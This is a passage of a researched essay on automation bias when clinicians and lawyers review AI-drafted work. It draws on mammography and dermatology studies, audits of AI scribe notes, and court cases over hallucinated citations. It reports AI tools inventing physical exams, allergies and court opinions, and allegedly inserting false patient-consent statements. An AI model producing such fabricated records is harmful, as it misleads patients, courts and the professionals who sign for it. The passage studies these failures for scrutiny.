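One result in the study went the other way. On 14 healthy cases where the software had wrongly marked something, readers correctly cleared 21% without the AI and 39% with it, a rise in *specificity*. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser credited experienced readers with good judgement about false alarms. Readers may instead have simply become more reluctant to recall patients, which would lead them to clear more healthy cases but also miss more cancers. The AI-assisted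 reading always came second, so this shift could have happened without the AI. A change that large over six weeks seems unlikely without it, but varying the order of the readings would have tested this.

Other eye-tracking evidence is more encouraging. Hall (2025) reports an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a different AI product. With it, they were slightly better overall at telling cancers from healthy cases, took no longer, and spent more time looking at the areas that contained lesions. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, the software helped them direct their attention to suspicious places. This fits the British result, because looking where the software points helps when it marks a tumour and does harm when it fails to mark one. How much a clinic gains or loses overall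 depends on how often the software is wrong, and Taib and colleagues deliberately chose a set in which it was wrong in 28 of 60 cases.

Language models can cite sources for their advice, which ought to make errors easier to catch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

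In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did. The cited passages were often on the right subject but lacked the information needed to support the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice.

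The experiment can't show that the citations caused the physicians to defer to the AI, because nobody assigned good and bad citations at random. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found it persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it. Even the overall gain in accuracy could come partly from a second chance to think, since no group reconsidered its answers without AI. Still, it seems reasonable to be wary of a citation that looks right at a glance.

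The physicians adopted the AI's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and rejected it in 65% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. People can also be more critical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% versus 85.0% when the first reader was human, because the software raised more false alarms.

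It is uncertain whether people catch errors any better or worse when a draft comes from an AI. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice that people had written, and labelled some of it as coming from AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. A partner may therefore be about as likely to miss errors in a junior lawyer's draft as in an AI's. However, an AI can produce far more drafts for one person to review than a junior could.

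### When errors are rare

In Biro's simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty. Good drafting software may make serious errors much less often, but that would make each remaining error harder to catch, because people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

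People who seldom find what they are searching for give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find. Up to a point, this is sensible. Suppose an odd-looking dose appears ten times as often in faulty drafts as in sound ones. If one draft in five is faulty, seeing such a dose raises the probability that the draft is faulty from 20% to 71%. If one draft in 500 is faulty, the probability rises from 0.2% to only 2%. A reviewer who ignores the dose in the second case will be right 98% of the time, but it would still be worth checking if the drug is dangerous.

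Better software can therefore leave fewer errors in signed documents while making the review nearly worthless. The figures below are invented, except for the catch rate of about one third in the first row.

| | Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Catch rate | Errors removed by reviewers | Errors left when signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older software | 200 | 33% | 66 | 134 |
| Better software | 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

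The patients in the second row are much safer, but almost none of that is due to the person who signed. If reviewers who already miss two thirds of errors stopped reading altogether, the number of surviving errors would rise by half. Any software that cut the number of faulty drafts by more than a third would more than make up for that. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but the errors left in good software's drafts may be the subtle ones that an attentive expert would have been most useful for catching.

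Research on the prevalence effect mostly concerns images, so it is less certain how strongly the effect applies to reading prose. But Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians in their experiment may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that computer-aided detection, an older name for software that marks suspicious areas, reduces the low prevalence effect when its marks are accurate. When the marks are inaccurate, people miss more cancers. Highlighting parts of a draft may involve the same trade-off, with reviewers catching more errors in the highlighted passages and fewer elsewhere.

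### Expertise, explanations and warnings

Experience gives some protection. When the suggestion was wrong in Dratsch's experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. An older analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, points in the opposite direction. Computer-aided detection raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy cases, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. Software that misses a cancer does more harm when the reader would have found it alone. So a hospital can't assume that poor software won't mislead its best readers, and it may lose the most accuracy when it relies on them to supervise that software.

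Explanations have a disappointing record of helping people catch AI errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When images also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, the reduction was 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

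Explanations add little to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when a visual explanation was added, which was not a significant further gain. Explanations can even make review worse. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which heat maps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. They also cite research in which people trusted answers more when the answers had citations, even randomly chosen ones.

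An explanation helps a reviewer most when checking it is faster than redoing the work. A heat map over the left lung shows where the model's prediction came from, but the doctor still has to decide whether the lung shows pneumonia. A citation should be easier to check, but the dermatologists often judged that the cited text supported a wrong answer, even with the text in front of them and the relevant sentences highlighted.

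Warnings do little better. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Chanda and colleagues mention a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians trained in AI less accurate. People who are warned usually learn that some of the output is wrong but not which part, so a doctor with thirty drafts to approve can believe the warning and still not know where to look more closely.

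Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions can't prevent automation bias may be a little too strong, though. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites several experiments in which people's over-reliance on a detection system changed depending on what they heard about it or how it presented its marks. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can also reduce automation bias. Signatures, which simulations leave out, are supposed to create that feeling.

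### From simulations to daily work

Biro's physicians were answering fictitious patients, so nobody could come to harm. In a clinic, a doctor may remember the child, know about the diabetes, and worry about being sued, all of which could raise the catch rate. Interruptions, tiredness, a longer queue and rarer errors would lower it. People also tend to take more care when they know researchers are watching. It isn't clear which influences are stronger, so the catch rate in real clinics could be higher or lower than one third.

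Clinicians can also discard a bad draft. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated check found 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians chose to use and 0.69 in the comparison group, so some filtering happens before editing.

Poor results also occur outside the laboratory. Roy and colleagues cite research by Fenton and colleagues on computer-aided detection in ordinary mammography practice. It used a score for how often a reader would rank a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. The score was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. The software is much older than the systems in the recent studies, so the result is better evidence that such harm can occur in practice than that current products cause it.

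Researchers who run a simulation know where the errors are, but the work is artificial. In the Northwestern field study the work was real, but no one had a list of the errors in the drafts. Planting errors in real patients' records would solve both problems, but it would put those patients at risk unless someone reliably removed the errors in time.

Comparable experiments on practising lawyers and auditors are hard to find, and the medical results may not transfer well. A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists by looking it up, which takes a minute or two and little insight. A lawyer who misses an invented case has probably not looked, while a doctor may read a draft with some care and still not think of ketoacidosis. A real case that doesn't support the argument is closer to the dermatologists' problem, because the source exists and concerns the right subject, so the lawyer has to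 read it carefully to rule it out. An auditor's job is harder still if a draft describes a test that nobody carried out. The sentence may be plausible and consistent with the rest of the file, so even a very attentive reader would have to look outside the draft to discover that it is false.

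## What do medical records show about clinicians who sign AI-drafted notes?

Some hospitals keep both the AI's draft and the signed note, so researchers can see what the clinician changed. Most clinicians edit most drafts, usually lightly, though some rewrite nearly everything and a few change almost nothing. Estimates of the share of drafts with errors range from about one in twenty to nearly all, depending largely on what counts as an error. Nobody seems to have measured how many of those errors remain after a clinician in an ordinary clinic signs the note.

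### From the exam room to the insurer

At the University of California, Irvine, where three of the studies below took place, a clinician runs the scribe software while talking to the patient. It transcribes the conversation and drafts up to four sections of a note: the history of the illness, the physical exam, the test results, and the assessment and plan. The clinician chooses which sections to insert into the patient's record, edits them, and signs.

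Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 of these clinicians about what goes wrong before they sign. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders, because a nurse had come into the room to discuss them. Several clinicians complained that when they said "possibly", the draft stated the diagnosis as fact.

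The software drafts notes only from audio, so some clinicians now say their findings aloud, such as "lungs are clear". The phrase in the draft then comes from the recording and isn't a hallucination. But the recording doesn't show whether the clinician used a stethoscope.

People who weren't in the room then rely on the signed note. Other clinicians use it to treat the patient and may copy parts of it into their own notes. Insurers use it to decide what to pay for. A neurosurgeon told Guo's team that a note sometimes has to show several weeks of physical therapy before an insurer will approve an operation. Clinicians also write with lawsuits in mind. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" in case the diagnosis turned out differently. If the AI drops the hedge and the clinician doesn't restore it, a court could later conclude that the clinician was more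 certain than they were.

### How much clinicians change

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month trial at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024, in which an AI scribe drafted 7,545 notes for 31 volunteer physicians. The vendor could supply editing figures for 960 individual notes. In the median note, the physician changed 9.0% of the words. Physicians signed 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%) without changing anything. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

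The physicians also rated 356 of the drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit. They found something missing in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and material that the AI had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. Taylor reports that 94.7% of the drafts were free from significant errors, meaning errors that the physician scored 4 or 5 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 5. The examples of a score of 3 include a draft that wrongly stated that the patient was on methadone, so a draft with no worse error than that would count among the 94.7%.

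The remaining 19 drafts (5.3%) had errors that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected them. These errors included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and a missing CT scan. If the same share held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained such an error. If physicians caught nine in ten, they would have signed about 40 notes with the error still there. If they caught only a third, as in Biro's simulation with patient messages, they would have signed about 270. The trial didn't measure what share they caught.

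The true error rate may well have been higher than the reported one. Physicians rating their own drafts know better than anyone what happened in the visit, but they can only report the errors they notice. These physicians were also early adopters, and most rated fewer drafts than Taylor's team had asked for.

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of notes, from Irvine. It compares 71,173 drafted sections from 34,726 visits with the final versions. Everyday medical terms, such as "high blood pressure", and clinical ones, such as "hypertension", both fell by almost 30% between draft and signature, so clinicians were mostly shortening the text rather than translating it into medical language.

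Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians by how much these counts changed. Most (175) edited moderately, and 28 made changes large enough to suggest that they were restructuring whole drafts. For the other four, the counts didn't change in any section. These four may still have read their drafts, because the method counts only terms in a dictionary and could miss a corrected dose or a "left" changed to "right".

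All of these figures leave out drafts that clinicians chose not to use. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 physicians, those who had a scribe used it in only about a third of visits. They reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Drafted replies to patients' messages are even easier to ignore. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a large New York health system using audit logs, which automatically record staff activity in the records system. Their overall rate of using the drafts was 19.4%, rising from 12% to 20% after the health system improved the AI's instructions.

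Rejecting a draft can be a form of review, and these staff were clearly not sending whatever the software gave them. But a log of unused drafts doesn't show whether someone read a draft and disliked it or ignored it and started typing. The low rate also doesn't show how carefully staff checked the drafts they did send.

### What an edit can and can't show

It would be convenient if unedited notes were the unread ones. The Davis figures suggest otherwise. Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so a physician who read every draft perfectly and changed only the errors would have left about two thirds of them untouched. In fact, physicians left only 15% untouched. They must have edited many notes that contained no error they would have reported, presumably for style, length or billing. (The two figures come from different samples of notes, but the gap is too large for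 that to matter much.)

A note can also need no editing because of what the clinician said during the visit. Some of the Irvine clinicians sum up each problem and its plan aloud at the end of a visit so that the software gets them right. A clinician who does this could read the draft closely, find nothing to change, and sign it, and the record would be the same as if they had signed it unread.

A doctor may edit a note but check very little of it. For example, she could shorten the history, delete a repeated paragraph, add a sentence for billing and sign, changing a quarter of the words without ever looking at the allergy list. The interviews suggest that this is at least possible. Of the 30 clinicians, 26 talked about editing to make notes more professional or quicker to read, 25 about billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and only 17 about correcting errors to keep the record accurate.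 These figures count what clinicians mentioned, not the edits they made, so they are only a rough guide to what clinicians do.

The content of the edits is more reassuring. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes. Tests and orders came up in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. In one example, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician, who must have read the line to catch the error, changed this to 500 mg. In another, a clinician replaced a firm diagnosis of an autoimmune disease with a suspected drug reaction after a blood test came back negative.

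So at least some clinicians check clinical facts as they edit. But Guo and colleagues selected notes that clinicians had edited, and did not check whether the final versions were right. A clinician who corrected the epilepsy drug may have missed a wrong dose two lines below. Estimating what share of errors clinicians catch would require looking for the errors they missed as well as the ones they corrected.

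A long run of unedited notes is more informative than a single unedited note. If about a third of a doctor's drafts contain something that needs changing, the chance that ten in a row need no changes is only about 2%. A doctor who signs ten in a row without an edit is therefore probably missing errors or letting them pass. This doesn't prove the doctor isn't reading the drafts, because people can read a draft and overlook an error, or decide that a small one isn't worth fixing.

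### How many drafts contain errors?

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested AI drafts directly. In June and August 2026, they put 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial AI scribes and obtained 565 notes. No real patients took part. The researchers wrote 40 of the consultations and took the rest from existing collections of mock or simulated visits.

An AI model searched each of the 565 notes twelve times. Eleven of the searches each targeted one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth was open-ended. The model proposed 13,678 possible errors and set aside those it rated unimportant, leaving 5,898. Two AI models from different companies then checked each of these against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 possible errors in 177 notes (31.3%).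 Several searches could find the same mistake, so the 618 probably represent about 265 distinct errors.

The most common problems concerned allergies and medications. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another scribe recorded a patient's ibuprofen for cramps as nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. Scribes also recorded plans as already carried out, such as a heart tracing the patient had yet to book.

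Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. This happened in ten consultations where the transcript made clear that no examination had taken place. In one, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't. The draft still had a physical exam section describing the rash.

This may be the most serious error in the audit for the purposes of a signature, because an examination is itself a check, and the draft records one that never happened. It is also among the easiest for the signing clinician to catch, since they know the visit was a phone call. A later reader is much less likely to catch it, because a doctor who finds a rash described under "physical exam" will reasonably assume that a clinician looked at it.

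The scribes had no access to patient records, which probably made them look worse than they would in some hospitals. They often invented a patient's name or sex when the recording didn't establish it, and one patient was given the name "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to the hospital's records would usually have these details. Excluding invented identities and dates reduces the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

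Two clinicians checked small random samples of the 618 confirmed errors. A physician who co-wrote the paper agreed with 20 of 21, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 she saw. But the samples also included 13 possible errors that the AI models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever somebody has flagged, which would be automation bias or something close to it.

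Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. The team discloses this and used none of the company's commercial products in the measurements. Such a company still benefits if buyers believe that scribes make many errors and that vendors' own figures are unreliable. The team has published its instructions to the models and its evidence for each error, so others can check much of the work. The results for each product can't be checked, because the scribes are anonymous and the notes are unpublished.

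### The effect of the counting standard

Fox and colleagues measured how much their choice of a strict review affected the results. They had one of the models judge 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes again, under a more lenient instruction. They told it to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. They also worked out what each of the two original models would have concluded alone.

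| Who judged, and under what instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 18% | 55% |
| Both, strict, with a third model settling disagreements | 10% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79% | 97% |

The same notes can therefore have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the instruction. Neither is the true rate, because the strict instruction is closer to a test for mistakes that nobody could reasonably defend, while the lenient one is closer to a clinician's check for anything that needs fixing before signing. By the lenient standard, almost every draft needed some work, which fits with how often the clinicians in Davis and Irvine edited theirs.

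The standard also affects which errors show up. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in earlier studies where people reviewed the notes, compared with 23% in Fox and colleagues' study. Their models confirmed about a quarter of the suspected inventions but only 6% of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a suspected invention by searching the transcript, but confirming an omission requires judging what belonged in the note. The team re-examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the models had rejected 10 of them because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

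Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help flagged them in 6.2% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed most of the faulty notes even though their only task was to look for errors. But they may have missed few if the reviewer was too sensitive, and the two percentages alone don't show which is true.

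The Davis physicians had concerns about 32% of their drafts, close to the 31.3% in Fox's audit, but the match is probably a coincidence. The Davis physicians were rating drafts of their own visits from memory, two years earlier and with a different product. Fox's figure would have been 55% under another equally defensible standard.

Fox and colleagues also had no human-written notes for comparison, but they cite another vendor's study in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a broader comparison by the Veterans Health Administration, in which researchers gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing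 who or what had written them.

The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI scribes' on all five visits. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The researchers deliberately made some of the recordings difficult. NEJM Clinician lists accented speech in two visits, background noise in one, and masks on both patient and clinician in another. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes struggled most with the noise and the masks.

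These scores measure overall quality, including organisation and usefulness, so they can't be converted into an error rate. The rating scale has also had mixed results. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores for the same note were almost unrelated. But random disagreement between raters is unlikely to explain a result that went the same way in all five visits. A better objection is that the clinicians wrote their notes from recordings, with no patient present and nobody waiting, and their notes might be worse on a busy afternoon.

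Both the audit and the Veterans study tested drafts before anyone had edited them. Some evidence suggests that editing helps a great deal. *For the record*, a 2026 review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites research on speech-recognition notes where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. I expect a smaller improvement with today's scribes, because a language model's mistakes usually read well, whereas a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense. Careful editing also takes time. In simulations cited by the same review, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes per draft, or an hour and a half for 20 patients.

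### Consent that patients say they never gave

*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) describes a case against a hospital and clinic group in San Diego that began using an AI scribe called Abridge in April 2025. Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp clinic that July and says he learned of the recording only when he read his notes afterwards. The complaint alleges that Abridge automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and that they "consented", even where no such conversation had taken place.

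California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and ArcaMax reports that the complaint cites a state law allowing damages of $5,000 per violation. The suit is a proposed class action on behalf of other patients as well. Sharp has declined to comment on the litigation. In May 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) still listed the suit among recent filings and reported no ruling. No ruling or settlement seems to have been publicly reported since.

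If the allegation is true, the signer was unusually well placed to catch the false statement. A doctor may not remember whether a patient said 50 mg or 500, but would usually know whether they had asked permission to record. The doctor may have skipped a line that appeared in every note, or assumed that someone at the front desk had asked. Either would be inattention rather than fabrication. If someone arranged for the sentence to appear automatically, that would be harder to excuse, since they would have known it would appear regardless of what happened during the visit.

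Some of the clinicians interviewed at Irvine wanted their hospital to standardise consent so that they wouldn't have to handle it themselves at every visit. That is reasonable, and a hospital could do it by having staff ask every patient at check-in. It would be easier to add the same consent sentence to every note, but then the records would be identical whether or not anyone had asked the patient.

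Farley and Saladrigas describe a similar claim about false consent entries in another California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*. Most of the other suits concern the recording rather than the note's contents. TechTarget reports that patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in April 2026, alleging that both used Abridge without consent. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) describes a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, claiming that it let Abridge use recordings to improve its products. Courts have so far disagreed about comparable claims over AI that listens to business phone calls. A federal court in California let one proceed in November 2025, and a federal court in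 Illinois dismissed another in January 2026.

The recording might be the best evidence of whether a doctor asked for consent, unless that conversation happened before it began. But Saucedo says the clinic told him the vendor could keep the file for about a month before deleting it. Even if a recording survives, patients may not be able to get it. The AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten jottings. A patient who disputes a signed note may then have only their own memory as evidence.

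## What have courts found when lawyers signed AI-written filings?

A court filing is easier to check than a disputed clinic note because anyone can look up the cases it cites. Judges have publicly described, many hundreds of times, how someone came to rely on cases that an AI had invented.

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers were trying to stop an injury claim against an airline from being dismissed. One used ChatGPT for the research, and the other signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited, at least six of which did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two supplied what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin's *AI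 Hallucination Cases* notes that Castel penalised them partly for defending the fakes instead of promptly correcting the record.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started his public database of such decisions in April 2025. It had 149 entries that June and 690 by mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). The count was 1,333 in April 2026 (Mukunda, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, 2026) and 2,334 by November 23 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

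Charlotin lists a decision if the court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material made up by an AI. This material is usually fake citations, but he also counts other invented content, and he also includes some decisions where the AI use was only alleged. Some courts gave only a warning, not a sanction. Most entries don't involve lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587.

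A smaller list of UK cases shows a similar pattern. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and had listed 100 by October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classes 64% as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly.

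New cases may be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, Robert reports, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but the recent quarters are probably incomplete. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the list had only 690 entries in mid-December 2025. He must have found about 250 older cases since then, apart from any decided in the last two weeks of that month. If he keeps finding old cases at that rate, much of the decline could disappear.

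Lawyers still need to check the output of AI products made for legal work. Courts usually don't record which AI tool a lawyer used, but Vaquill found that 30 to 40 of the 117 US lawyer entries that identify the tool involve a product sold to lawyers. Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research systems that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Current versions may well do better.

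### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

The best-documented failure by a large firm came in April 2026. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, represented liquidators whom a British Virgin Islands court had put in charge of companies linked to the Prince Group. US prosecutors accuse the group's chairman of running forced-labor scam compounds in Cambodia. On April 9 the firm filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan, seeking the power to protect assets and issue subpoenas before the court decided whether to recognise the foreign case. It sought some of these powers *ex parte*, meaning before the other side could respond.

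Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented companies opposing the motion, found the errors. Andrew Dietderich, the Sullivan & Cromwell partner in charge, heard about them on the evening of Thursday, April 16. On Saturday he wrote to the judge, Martin Glenn, admitting that the motion contained AI hallucinations and attaching three pages of corrections (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) counts roughly 40 errors, including wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that aren't in the cited cases.

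At least one error concerned the substance of the request. The firm was asking for ex parte relief, and its motion quoted a section of the Bankruptcy Code as permitting relief "on an ex parte basis". The opposing companies told the court that the Code contains no such language, and the firm removed the passage in its correction.

The firm had the safeguards that people usually recommend. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and the firm tracked completion. The firm told them in training to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every citation an AI gave them. The firm also had a general process for reviewing citations, whether or not a lawyer had used AI for the draft. Dietderich told the judge that the lawyers had not followed the AI policy. The citation review then missed the AI's inaccurate citations, along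 with other errors that appeared to be at least partly human.

If two checks each independently caught 90% of errors, only one error in 100 would get past both, so a draft would need about 1,200 errors for a dozen to survive. The motion can't have started with nearly that many. Either at least one check caught far fewer than 90% of errors, or the same errors tended to get past both. Dietderich did not say whether someone had looked up the cases and missed the problems or had barely looked at all.

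Layers of review can also weaken each other if the drafter, the citation checker and the partner each rely on the others. Above the Law adds that when AI writes the draft, lawyers get involved later and may edit it less. It describes a proper check as a junior lawyer printing out every case and comparing it line by line, then a more senior lawyer doing the same. An emergency motion leaves little time for that. These explanations are plausible, but nobody outside the firm knows which apply here.

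The firm had records to prove that its lawyers had taken the training, but Dietderich's letter mentions no comparable record of anyone opening the cited cases. It is also unclear who did the drafting. In *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?*, Lat assumes it was a junior lawyer and praises Dietderich for signing the letter alone and blaming nobody else.

On April 23, Judge Glenn granted the corrected motion. His *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* mentions neither the AI errors nor any sanction. He relies on *Soundview Elite*, a decision that the original motion had cited with the wrong volume, page and year. The firm's legal argument was evidently sound enough to win, although the original motion rested partly on citations that nobody had properly checked.

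Boies Schiller's lawyers also apologised earlier in 2026, for hallucinated content in a filing against Amazon, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. A lawyer at another firm on the same side had used AI, and Boies Schiller missed the errors, although it caught those in its opponent's filing. Two incidents can't establish much, but they are what one would expect if catching these errors depends more on motive than on skill.

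### Signing for someone else's work

A US lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry, so signing without checking the citations makes that certification false even if the citations turn out to be right. Courts have penalised lawyers who signed such filings but never used the AI themselves. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a motion did not exist. The federal judge in Wyoming fined the lawyer who had used the AI tool $3,000 and removed that lawyer's permission to appear in the case. The judge also fined two colleagues $1,000 each because they had let their signatures go on the motion without reading it.

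Other judges have been more forgiving. In 2026, a Delaware court found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over fake citations, but it imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it. Lawyers from other states often need a local lawyer to join them in a case. If that lawyer sees a brief only when it is due, the second signature adds almost no protection.

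A lawyer who hires someone else to write a filing is still responsible for it. In *Reddy v. Saroya*, a contractor had drafted a written argument containing invented citations, and the Alberta Court of Appeal held that the lawyer who filed it "bears ultimate responsibility" (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*).

Expert witnesses sign for their own knowledge, so an invented source may damage them more than it would a lawyer. *Kohls v. Ellison* concerned a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings of candidates. The state defended the law with a declaration that Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, signed under penalty of perjury. He had used the AI model GPT-4o to help draft it and had not noticed that it cited two nonexistent academic articles and gave the wrong authors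 for a third. In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected one. She did not object to his using AI for research, but wrote that the fake citations had shattered his credibility with the court.

Excluding the whole declaration was harsh on the state, since much of it may have been accurate. But judges rely on experts because they can't easily assess the science themselves. Once this judge learned that the expert hadn't checked some of his sources, she had little basis for trusting the rest.

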